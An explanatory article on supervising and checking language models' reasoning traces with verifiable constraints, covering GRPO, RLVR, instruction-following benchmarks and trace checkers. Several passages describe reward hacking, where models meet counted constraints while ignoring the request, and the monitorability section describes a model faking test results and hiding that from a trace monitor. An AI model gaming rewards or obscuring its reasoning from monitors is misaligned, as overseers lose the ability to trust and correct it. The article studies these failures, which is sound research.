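# Supervising and checking a language model's reasoning with verifiable constraints: gains and risks

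## What does it mean to supervise a model's reasoning as well as its answer?

Many current language models write out some working before they answer. They may restate the problem, try an approach, and sometimes abandon it. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Supervising a model's reasoning means using the trace as well as the answer. During training, a developer can reward some traces over others. Later, people or programs can read traces to check the work or to learn what the model is doing.

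The boundary between a model's reasoning trace and its answer is usually clear. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the trace as the tokens between special markers that the model puts around its reasoning, and the main response as everything after them. Software can therefore separate the two and score either one alone.

Take a small request: "Describe the town in exactly three sentences, use the word harbour twice, and use no commas." A model might write this trace:

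> I need exactly three sentences, so I'll write one for the setting, one for the market and one for the evening. "Harbour" has to appear twice, so I'll use it once in the first sentence and once in the last. I can't use commas, so I'll avoid lists.

The answer follows:

The town climbs a steep hill above a stone harbour. Its market square fills with farmers and fishmongers every Saturday morning. At dusk the lamps along the harbour come on one by one.

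The trace contains a plan for each requirement and a statement of the result. A weaker trace would contain only a restatement of the three requirements and a promise to follow them. *Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this lazy reasoning.

All three requirements are verifiable constraints, meaning that a program or other fixed procedure can decide whether a text satisfies them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 kinds of verifiable instruction, including limits on the number of sentences, a required count for a keyword, and a ban on commas. A few lines of code can count the sentence endings and the matches for "harbour" and search for a comma. But someone still has to decide whether "harbours" counts and whether the full stop in "St. Ives" ends a sentence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few instructions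 are verifiable in every case. In their example, a model ends an email with the required line but sets it in bold, and a simple string comparison marks the email wrong.

No such program checks the rest of the request, "describe the town". The text "Harbour. Harbour. Town." passes all three tests without describing the town. A model that earned its reward this way would be reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend.

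A checker is anything that determines whether a claim, a step or an answer is right. It may be a short program, a solver, a proof assistant (software that confirms each step of a formal proof) or a second language model acting as judge. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) sorts checkers into symbolic, learned and hybrid types. A hybrid might run a program's tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style. A judging model can also assess whether a description is vivid, but that does not make vividness a verifiable constraint.

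### How training reaches the trace

Developers shape a model's reasoning traces mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses that developers have chosen, including their traces. Training makes each token of an example more probable given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

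*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training algorithm GRPO, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Both methods adjust the log-probability of every token in a text, with a coefficient that sets the strength of the adjustment. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody selected the text, and the coefficient is 1 for every token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative.

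Imitation involves no checking. If an example trace contains the words "no commas" above an answer with a comma in it, the model still learns the phrase. Verma explains in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in the model's attempts. If a model never meets all three harbour constraints at once, there is no successful attempt to strengthen. Developers therefore often train by imitation first and use reinforcement learning second. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes doing this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where it trained the model on some thousands of example responses with readable, conversational traces before applying reinforcement learning. It had trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone.

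The reward can come from a program. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier systems commonly relied on a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function that returns a fixed positive number for a correct response and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* applied RLVR to mathematical answers and to constraints from the list by Zhou and colleagues.

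An outcome reward is computed from the final answer alone. For the harbour request, the simplest outcome reward is 1 if all three constraints hold and 0 if any fails. An outcome reward can also give partial credit. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025) add up a weighted reward for each constraint. Wang and colleagues give 0.20 for an exact sentence count and 0.10 for an exact keyword count, with a bonus of 1 when every constraint holds.

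### One number for every token

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns these rewards into changes in the model. Suppose the model answers the harbour request four times. The first response passes. The second uses "harbour" only once, the third runs to four sentences, and the fourth passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO compares each response with its own group and computes an advantage:

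advantage = (reward − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every response in the group answers the same request, so the comparison accounts for the request's difficulty without a second network to estimate it.

GRPO then assigns each response's advantage to every token in its trace and answer. For each token, it divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability when the model wrote the response, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Once the ratio has moved more than a set distance from 1 in the favoured direction, typically about 20 per cent, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. This clipping keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. A separate penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

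A prompt contributes more to training when its responses earn more varied rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass-or-fail rewards, leaving aside the clipping and the penalty, the update for one prompt is a direction, from the average failing response towards the average passing one, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. This standard deviation equals √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) ÷ *G* when *k* out of *G* responses pass. In a group of four, it is 0.5 with two passes, 0.43 with one, and zero when all pass or all fail. Groups in which every response fails are common on hard requests. For example, if a model succeeds one time in twenty, a group of eight has about a two-in-three chance of containing no success. Partial credit reduces this problem because responses that all fail overall can still differ in how many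 constraints they meet.

Because the advantage is uniform across a response, GRPO adjusts the probability of every step in the trace according to the response's result, regardless of whether the step itself is sound. If the fourth response passed although its trace contained the false statement that "harbour" appears in the second sentence, GRPO would make that statement more probable. The second response failed on the keyword count, so its good plan for avoiding commas becomes less probable. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies the lack of an explicit mechanism for crediting individual steps as a limitation of outcome-only GRPO.

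Over many groups, such accidents partly cancel. A habit that causes failures appears more often in failing responses, so training makes it less common. But training doesn't consistently correct a false statement that has no effect on the answer. So an outcome reward strongly trains the trace, even though no one has looked at its contents.

A trace reward, also called a process reward, is computed from the trace itself. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a learned model, called a process reward model, scores each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised rewards of +1, −1 and −1, tokens in the first step get an advantage of −1, those in the second get −2 and those in the third get −1. Training therefore most strongly discourages the second step, where the error entered, but it also discourages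 the sound first step because the later steps have negative rewards.

A reward for the reasoning trace need not score each step separately. To stop the model mixing English and Chinese, *DeepSeek-R1* measured the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language and added that share to the total reward. GRPO then applies the total to the whole response, as before.

### Three kinds of constraint

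"Constraints over reasoning" can mean requirements on the answer, on the form of the trace, or on the truth of its contents. Each kind requires a different checker.

The harbour request as it stands imposes answer constraints. Although much of the trace is about these constraints, the checker tests only the three sentences at the end, so a developer who rewards a pass is using an outcome reward.

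Form constraints apply to the trace as a piece of text. One of the instructions in *ReasonIF* is "When reasoning, refrain from the use of any commas." The harbour trace above breaks that rule repeatedly, while the answer below it has no commas. Other instructions in the set fix the trace's language, cap its length or demand a structured data format. DeepSeek's language reward and its reward for placing the working between the right markers are also based on form constraints. A developer could also require one line in the trace for each constraint in the request. A program can confirm that the lines are there, but this check would accept a line stating that "harbour" appears nine times whether or not that was true.

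Catching that line requires a truth constraint, a rule that the claims in the trace must be correct. The statement that "harbour" appears in sentences one and three is easy to test against the answer. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a more general check, which translates a trace into a formal language, then tests the problem's standing rules at every intermediate state and its goal at the last one. In a puzzle with a forbidden square, a route that crosses the square fails even if it ends in the right place. Some rules are hard to translate, such as a natural-language statement that one rule of a game outranks another. Other statements in a trace can't be checked against any fact, such as a statement that the middle sentence ought to be about the market.

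A response can meet any one of these demands and fail the others. The fourth response in the group above had a correct answer but a false claim in its trace. A model could also correctly record that its answer has two commas and submit it anyway.

Truth constraints also don't establish whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from validity, which requires that a trace's steps be correct and follow from what precedes them. A model might arrive at its three sentences through internal computation that never appears as text, and write a plan that happens to match them. Every claim in that plan would pass a checker that compares claims with the answer. Bista warns readers against taking chain-of-thought text as a guarantee of reasoning.

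### Why grade the trace, and why not

One reason to grade traces is that outcome rewards don't separate the good steps in a response from the bad ones. A checker that found the miscounted "harbour" in the second response could discourage that step without discouraging the plan for the commas. This helps more when the reasoning is longer, which is why early studies of process supervision concentrated on multi-step mathematics. The gain depends on the checker. Bista cautions that a learned step scorer may favour steps that merely look plausible, so the model learns to sound right while becoming less reliable. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

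People also hope to use traces as evidence about the model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the written trace, which serves as working memory and which people can read by default. When training rewards only the answer, it doesn't directly reward the model for making its trace look acceptable, so the trace may reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. A model has little occasion to misbehave on the harbour request, but it has more when repairing software, and if it writes in its trace that it will fake a test result, an automated monitor reading the trace can raise an alarm. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from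 its trace.

The two hopes conflict. If a developer rewards the model for every constraint it reports having checked, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write "checked" for each one, whether or not the answer satisfies it. If the developer instead penalises any mention of faking tests, the model may stop faking them, or it may keep faking them without mentioning it, which is called obfuscation. Korbak and colleagues name direct supervision of the trace as one of the ways monitorability could degrade, and later experiments have tested this.

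They do not rule out process supervision entirely. It might also lead models to reason more safely, and they think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in alignment. Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't protect it completely either, because the same network writes the trace and the answer, so training answers to please a judge can alter the traces as well. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that the value of traces as evidence is already in doubt, because models are getting better at working without them, and proposes training for monitorability explicitly. The trace would then be a training target, with the reward tied to how much it helps a reader predict what the model does.

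## Does reasoning about each constraint help a model satisfy it?

Asking an ordinary model to reason before it answers has usually made it worse at following verifiable constraints, even though a model that has just written "no commas" in its trace ought to be less likely to put a comma in its answer. Researchers test this by running the same prompts with and without reasoning and using code to count how many constraints each answer meets. Training a model to reason removes much of the loss, but the benefit depends on the kind of constraint. A model can also learn from the training reward to satisfy the constraints and neglect the request.

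### How researchers score an answer against its constraints

Much of the evidence comes from IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built from their 25 kinds of verifiable instruction. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint, and the instruction-level score is the share of all constraints met. Each score has a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts an answer that passes after the scorer removes some formatting or an opening or closing line, so the email whose required last line was in bold would pass.

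By mid-2025 IFEval no longer separated models well. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many leading models, some with as few as two billion parameters, scored above 80, and concluded that most had overfitted to IFEval's constraint types. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types. One type requires every word's length to be a prime number, and another requires twice as many statements as questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, scored below 50 per cent.

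Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types for training, separate from the 58 used for testing. RLVR on verifiable constraints, which they call IF-RLVR, raised an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The largest gain was on rules about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1.

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) computes the reward with two checkers. Code checks "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges "soft" ones, such as style. Each checker returns 1 only if the response meets all its constraints, and the reward is the average of the two scores. If the harbour request also demanded a mournful tone, a cheerful answer with perfect counts would get a reward of 0.5.

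There is good evidence for having code check hard constraints and a reasoning model check soft ones. In a preliminary test, each checker had to pick the better of two responses. When the worse one broke only hard constraints, code chose correctly in 60.6 per cent of cases and QwQ-32B in 31.5 per cent. On soft constraints, code was correct in 13.2 per cent and QwQ-32B in 48.1 per cent. Training with both checkers raised a Tulu 3 model's strict prompt-level score on IFEval from 68.4 to 84.5, compared with 81.7 when QwQ-32B checked everything and 74.7 with code alone. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason at length before answering, the score with both checkers dropped to 76.9. This suggests that reasoning about constraints helps a judge, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helps the model writing the answer.

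Such judges are slow and imperfect. QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds to score a batch, roughly 80 per cent of each training step. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, instead trained a small classifier without human labels. They added constraints to a request one at a time, using the response written after each addition as an example of compliance and the one written just before as a violation. The classifier scored a group of responses in 0.3 seconds, against 35.7 for QwQ-32B, but agreed less well with human rankings (a Kendall correlation of 0.61, against 0.73). A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with it gained ten points on IFEval and kept its average on six general tests, including competition mathematics. More recent judges are still less accurate than people. On *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which covers a wider range of constraints, the Kendall correlation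 was 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.76 for human annotators.

### Asking an ordinary model to think first

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) present the clearest evidence that reasoning can make models worse at satisfying constraints in *When Thinking Fails*. They gave models the same prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and scored only the answers. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse with reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2 to 59.0, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost more than eight points. Only Mixtral-8x7B improved, from 53.0 to 56.4. On ComplexBench, a harder set whose constraints depend on one another, every model did worse with reasoning, some very slightly.

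Some models trained to reason lost little when they reasoned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6 without its thinking mode and 90.2 with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3, compared with 85.2 for DeepSeek-V3, the related model without reasoning training, although Li and colleagues caution that such pairs may differ in other training too. Two small models trained on R1's outputs lost more, about three and six points, when the prompt told them to reason.

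Li and colleagues then read all the IFEval cases and more than a thousand from ComplexBench, and sorted the changes into four patterns. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or wrapping the output in quotation marks, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It did harm when the model focused on content and overlooked a simple mechanical rule, such as a word limit or a lowercase-only requirement. It also did harm when the model added seemingly useful content that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

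One reported success for reasoning about structure came from a prompt that asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name a fashion company, put the name in double angular brackets, and repeat the request before responding. The model repeated the request only when it reasoned first. Yet the reasoning trace never mentions repeating the request, and it settles on the name "Cipher", while the answer proposes "Thread". Something about the run with reasoning led to a better answer, but it was hardly the plan in the trace.

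To explain the losses, Li and colleagues measured how much the model attends to the constraints while it writes the answer. At each new token, a transformer layer distributes attention weights over the earlier tokens. GPT-4o marked which prompt tokens stated constraints. If *C* is the set of those tokens and *a*ⱼ is the weight on token *j*, averaged over the layer's attention heads, then

constraint attention = (1 ÷ |*C*|) × Σ *a*ⱼ, summed over the tokens *j* in *C*

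Averaging this over all the tokens of the answer gives one number per layer for each run. The attention drop is the direct run's number minus the reasoned run's. The drop was positive in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it was larger on average where reasoning had turned a good answer bad than where it had helped.

Part of this drop occurs because attention weights add up to one, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning between the prompt and the answer leave less weight for the prompt, whether or not the model has lost track of the rules. The difference between the cases that reasoning helped and those it harmed is more interesting, but it is a correlation. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance, which is evidence against distance alone as the explanation.

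Reasoning after a draft worked better than reasoning before one, at least on simple instructions. When 14 models reviewed their first reasoning and answer and could revise both, 11 scored higher on IFEval than they had on that first attempt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 57.7 to 74.3, compared with 63.6 without reasoning. A draft gives the model something definite to count. But the smallest models got worse, and on ComplexBench the review lowered the scores of 10 of the 14 models. The most consistent remedy was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that predicted when to skip reasoning.

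### Does the harm persist in newer models?

The effect persists, but it is small on average and no longer uniform. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran a cleaner comparison by switching the thinking mode on and off in the same models. The weights and task prompts stay the same, so differences in training can't explain the result. With thinking on, five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, lost between 0.55 and 3.52 points on IFEval's prompt-level score. Of Tencent's four Hunyuan models, three gained between 1.5 and 3.3 points and one didn't change.

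The table gives instruction-level scores from both studies. Li and colleagues used loose scoring and Senthil Kumar used strict scoring, so scores can be compared fairly only within each row.

| Model | Kind of reasoning | IFEval without | IFEval with | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | prompted | 75.2 | 59.0 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | prompted | 85.6 | 77.3 | Li and colleagues |
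| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | built in | 90.6 | 90.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | built in | 70.3 | 67.3 | Senthil Kumar |
| Qwen3-14B | built in | 82.7 | 82.1 | Senthil Kumar |
| Hunyuan-4B | built in | 71.5 | 72.7 | Senthil Kumar |

The average changes were small, but between 10 and 20 per cent of prompts switched between pass and fail when Senthil Kumar turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models. With thinking on, the models tended to do better on constraints that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a word count, a letter tally or a set number of placeholders. They did worse on constraints on exact form, which a single stray character can break, such as avoiding commas, writing only in lowercase, ending with a fixed phrase or repeating the prompt verbatim.

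Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 partly reflects how the groups were chosen. The Hunyuan results are stronger evidence because the groups were already fixed, and they show a wider split. Counting and coordination improved by 11 to 20 points in all four models, while exact form declined by 5 to 10. These results agree with Li and colleagues' findings on commas, lowercase text and letter counts, but not on quotation marks, where Li and colleagues report that reasoning helps. Senthil Kumar's results are the better guide here because they come from fixed weights and complete counts, while Li and colleagues drew their patterns from reading individual cases.

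Some of the damage comes from longer answers, which give the model more chances to make a mistake. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on exact-form constraints was around 2 points instead of 8.5, and the gain on counting and coordination mostly remained. This correction is rough because matching by length leaves out the cases in which thinking changed the length most.

Senthil Kumar also tested whether a trace that addresses a constraint leads to an answer that satisfies it. A small search-ranking model scored passages of each Qwen3 trace for relevance to the constraint, and the highest passage score was used as the score for the whole trace. For the counting and coordination constraints, the correlation between relevance and success was about 0.02, which is practically zero. Average relevance was highest in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a pass into a fail.

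Senthil Kumar interprets this as an execution gap, in which the model considers the rule but fails to follow it. The model may instead reason longest about the constraints it finds hardest, which would produce the same pattern even if the reasoning helped. Another possible explanation is that a search-ranking model can't distinguish a correct count from a wrong one. Still, the result is evidence against rewarding a trace merely for mentioning each constraint, because mentioning a constraint predicts so little about whether the model will satisfy it.

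A further experiment suggests that the two effects arise at different stages. Where switching the thinking mode had changed the outcome, Senthil Kumar copied internal activations from the successful run into the failed one, using only those computed while the model read the prompt, before it wrote any trace. Of the exact-form failures, 52 per cent were repaired by at least one such transplant, compared with only 31 per cent of the counting and coordination failures. This is what one would expect if the benefit for counting comes from work done in the trace. However, the two groups aren't directly comparable, because the exact-form failures happened with thinking on and the others with thinking off.

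Results from October 2026 on character-level tasks are also mixed. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking than with it when the prompt contained one worked example, and thinking made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks it had nearly mastered. None of these comparisons with and without thinking includes a current frontier model, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to more capable models.

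### Training a model to reason about instructions

Prompted reasoning may fail because the reasoning is poor, as Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*. When told to think first, the models they tested only briefly paraphrased the instructions, much as in the lazy reasoning that Wang and colleagues described. On ComplexBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote an average of 80 tokens of reasoning before training with RAIF, the method the paper proposes, and about 300 afterward.

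RAIF samples a group of responses to each prompt and updates the model with GRPO. The reward has two parts. The first is +1 if the response puts its reasoning and its answer between the right markers and −1 if it doesn't. The second is +2 if the answer meets every applicable constraint, a partial score if it meets some, and −2 if it meets none. Code checks the constraints it can, and a judging model returns true or false for the rest. Apart from checking the markers, the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning.

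Two additions are meant to improve the traces. One is supervised fine-tuning on responses from DeepSeek-R1, including their reasoning, alongside the reinforcement learning. This teaches a weak model the format early and gives it examples of thorough reasoning. It also discourages answers that satisfy the constraints in garbled prose.

The other addition is a filter. For each prompt, the model also produces a group of responses with the reasoning left empty. Training uses the prompt only if

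highest answer reward with reasoning ≥ lowest answer reward without reasoning

The formula doesn't support Qin and colleagues' statement that the filter guarantees every retained trace is "causally linked to better instruction-following performance". Suppose that, without reasoning, three responses to the harbour request meet all the constraints and a fourth meets none. With reasoning, one response meets a single constraint and three meet none. Reasoning has made the model worse, but the best response with reasoning still beats the worst one without it. The filter therefore keeps the group, and GRPO strengthens the trace that led to one constraint out of three. Whenever even one response without reasoning meets no constraints, it earns the lowest possible reward, so the filter can't reject the prompt.

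The filter also keeps or drops whole groups, so a useless trace stays in if another trace in its group did well. Even a strict comparison of individual responses would not separate the effect of the trace from random variation in sampling. To show that a trace caused an improvement, someone would have to change the trace and see whether the answer changed.

The filter may still be worthwhile as a way to choose training prompts. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score over seven instruction benchmarks was 67.9 with neither the filter nor imitation, 71.2 with the filter alone, 72.1 with imitation alone and 73.4 with both. But training on mathematics problems alone, without the filter or imitation, also reached 72.1. The full method scored only 64.8 when it used the instruction data without the mathematics problems. Much of the recovery from bad prompted reasoning therefore seems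 to come from practice at reasoning in general.

The headline gains also need careful interpretation. Prompted reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average across seven benchmarks by 11.8 points, while RAIF training raised it to 11.7 points above the model's original direct answers. Imitation alone had produced a gain of 9.1 points. On IFEval, the benchmark scored by code, the model finished at 44.9, slightly below its score of 45.3 before any training. The seven-billion-parameter model gained 0.85 points overall but lost almost three on IFEval. Other models improved on IFEval, including Ministral-8B, which rose from 59.5 to 72.6.

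These comparisons are also between a trained model that reasons and an untrained model that doesn't, so some of the improvement could come from practice with constraints rather than from reasoning. Qin and colleagues report no control run in which they trained the same model on the same rewards without the reasoning.

A result from Pyatkin and colleagues looks closer to that control. They applied IF-RLVR to base models, which have had no assistant training, using a template that asked for reasoning before the answer. They compared these with models that had already had assistant training. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, the model trained from the Llama 3.1 base scored 54.1, and the Tulu 3 model built on the same base scored 44.6. For Qwen2.5, the scores were 53.7 and 45.9. The models with earlier assistant training scored higher on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints.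 Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves generalisation.

Reasoning about each constraint may help a model satisfy it, but the starting models also differ. A base model hasn't been trained to answer in a particular way, so training could more easily shift its answers toward whatever the reward favours. Other settings may also have varied. The runs with the reasoning template allowed responses of up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard settings, and removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The Qwen2.5 model trained from base scored high on IFBench but did poorly as a general assistant, scoring 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares the overall quality of responses, and 15.3 on grade-school mathematics.

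### Meeting the constraints and missing the request

The AlpacaEval result points to a wider problem that also affects models with assistant training. IF-RLVR lowered the Tulu 3 model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3 while its constraint scores rose sharply. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the model was asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response had to contain at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords, "interview" at least five times and six highlighted passages. The model just repeated the highlighted keywords and didn't answer the pricing question.

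This is the same reward hacking as "Harbour. Harbour. Town.", and Pyatkin and colleagues also call it over-optimisation. *LIFT* (2026) traces it to the fact that neither IFEval nor IFBench measures how well a response does the main task. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a general reward model. A response that earned any reward for its constraints received an extra 1 if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back from 44.6 to 30.

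Later models have the same problem. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three strong judging models rate how well frontier models answered IFBench requests. The models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models they compared answered well without the constraint, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 on one request without its constraint. When the prompt also called for exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which got full marks from the code that checks the constraint and 2.00 from the judges. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score, so it would count that reply as a success.

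Yoon and colleagues then ran IF-RLVR themselves on five configurations of small open models, including Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Some loss of quality is acceptable when a constraint is awkward, such as one requiring words in alphabetical order. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training, and the difficulty of the constraints can't account for that drop.

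Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and response *y*,

p(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ p(*c* | *x*, *y*) × p(*y* | *x*)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the code measures. The second, which IF-RLVR leaves out, is how plausible the response would be as an answer to the request alone. Simply rewarding that plausibility also fails. A model trained this way learned to repeat predictable phrases, and its responses more than tripled in length and halved in quality.

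Their remedy, CALIF, rewards plausibility only within limits. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. Each answer is scored by its average log-probability per token given the request alone. The score of the answer written with the constraints sets the lower bound, and the score of the other sets the upper bound. During training, a response that falls between the bounds and meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus. A response below the lower bound keeps the ordinary constraint reward, and one above the upper bound gets no reward. With CALIF, average quality held at 4.59 while constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64. This rise was less than half as large as the one from IF-RLVR, so part of IF-RLVR's gain seems to have depended on neglecting the request.

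Answer quality fell in every configuration, with thinking on or off, but reasoning may have limited how far the damage spread. On three further benchmarks with broader grading criteria, Yoon and colleagues found that the two Qwen3 models improved after IF-RLVR on 9 of 18 measures with thinking on and on 3 of 18 with thinking off. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise, but this is the closest comparison so far of the same constraint rewards applied to the same models with and without a reasoning trace.

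## Which parts of a reasoning trace can be checked, and how reliably?

Rewards such as IF-RLVR and RAIF test the answer and, at most, the markers around the trace. A checker can also test, from roughly the easiest to the hardest, whether the trace has the required format, whether it mentions every constraint, whether each claim is true, whether each step follows from earlier ones, and whether the answer agrees with the trace. A few lines of code can test the format with almost no errors. The harder checks usually depend on another language model at some point, and that model causes most of the errors.

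### Five checks on the harbour trace

On the harbour trace, a format rule such as one line per constraint would let three lines of nonsense through.

A program could test whether a trace mentions every constraint by searching for "three sentences", "harbour" and "commas". It would wrongly accept "I'll ignore the rule about commas" and wrongly reject "full stops will be the only punctuation", which does address the rule. A judging model could avoid both mistakes, but Senthil Kumar's results suggest that even a good test of mention would predict little about the answer.

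Checking whether claims are true is more informative, but it reveals little when the trace claims little. "The first sentence has no commas" is true of the harbour answer, and would still be true if the second sentence had five commas. The original trace contains more plans than claims, so the checker must first turn "I'll use it once in the first sentence and once in the last" into a statement about the finished text.

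Checking whether each step follows from earlier ones tests the reasoning itself. The plan to use "harbour" once in the first sentence and once in the last is sound, because that makes two uses if the middle sentence has none. The step "I can't use commas, so I'll avoid lists" has a gap, because a sentence without a list can still have a comma, as in "At dusk, the lamps come on". A strict checker should reject that step even though the answer has no commas. The same checker would accept a trace in which the model misread the request as asking for four sentences and then planned four, because the plan follows from the misreading.

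The last check compares the trace with the answer. The trace plans one sentence each on the setting, the market and the evening, and the answer has them in that order. A program can confirm the positions of "harbour", but checking the topics requires a judging model. The trace and answer can agree and still break the rule, for example if the trace plans four sentences and the answer has four. Agreement also doesn't establish that the trace is faithful to how the model produced the answer.

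### Parsing claims from a fixed schema

The simplest way to make claims checkable is to have the model write them in a fixed order and wording. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, did this for chess. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 artificial traces, each covering three candidate moves. For each move, the trace listed any capture, check or mate, a likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning. A program can then use simple pattern matching to find a claim, such as a win rate of 87.03 per cent, and compare it with the chess engine Stockfish's figure. Each type of claim gets a score between 0 and 1.

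This check doesn't use a language model, so it takes little compute and its verdicts are repeatable. The results also show that traces can do well on some of the five checks and badly on others. After training by imitation alone, Qwen3-8B had learned the format, and in 96 per cent of positions it recommended the move with the highest win rate in its own trace. But much of what the traces claimed was wrong, and their win rates differed from the engine's by 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

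A schema for the harbour request could include the line "harbour: sentence 1, sentence 3, total 2". This method can check only the claims that the schema's designer thought to include, and it needs a reference to compare them with. A chess engine provides one for chess, although its win rates are estimates. Few ordinary requests have an equivalent reference.

### Translating prose into something a program can test

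A checker has to translate a trace written in ordinary prose before checking it. *VeryTrace* uses language models to do this in two stages. One model reads only the request and lists the initial facts, assumptions and constraints. It isn't given the trace, so it can't omit a constraint because the trace ignored it. A second model turns the trace into typed steps. A "compute" step assigns a value using an executable expression, an "assume" step introduces a premise, a "deduce" step includes its premises and rule of inference, and a "conclude" step gives the answer.

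For the harbour request, the state could consist of the number of sentences, uses of "harbour" and commas so far, all starting at zero. Writing the first sentence raises the first two counts to 1. The ban on commas is an invariant, so the comma count must be 0 in every state, while the goals of three sentences and two uses of "harbour" must be met only in the final state. A program reruns every calculation, tests every constraint that can be written as code, and confirms that no step relies on a later one. A judging model checks constraints such as "describe the town", along with the assumptions, the deductions and the conclusion.

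The program can do much more of this work in some tasks than in others. Code tested 36 to 43 per cent of the constraints in robot-planning tasks, 10.8 per cent in problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and 0.8 per cent in CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. It tested 62 to 71 per cent of the compute steps in the planning tasks, 81 per cent in AIME and 3 per cent in CLUTRR. The judging model decided the rest. On grade-school mathematics solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which human experts marked the errors, the whole system accepted 9.7 per cent of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4 per cent of the sound ones.

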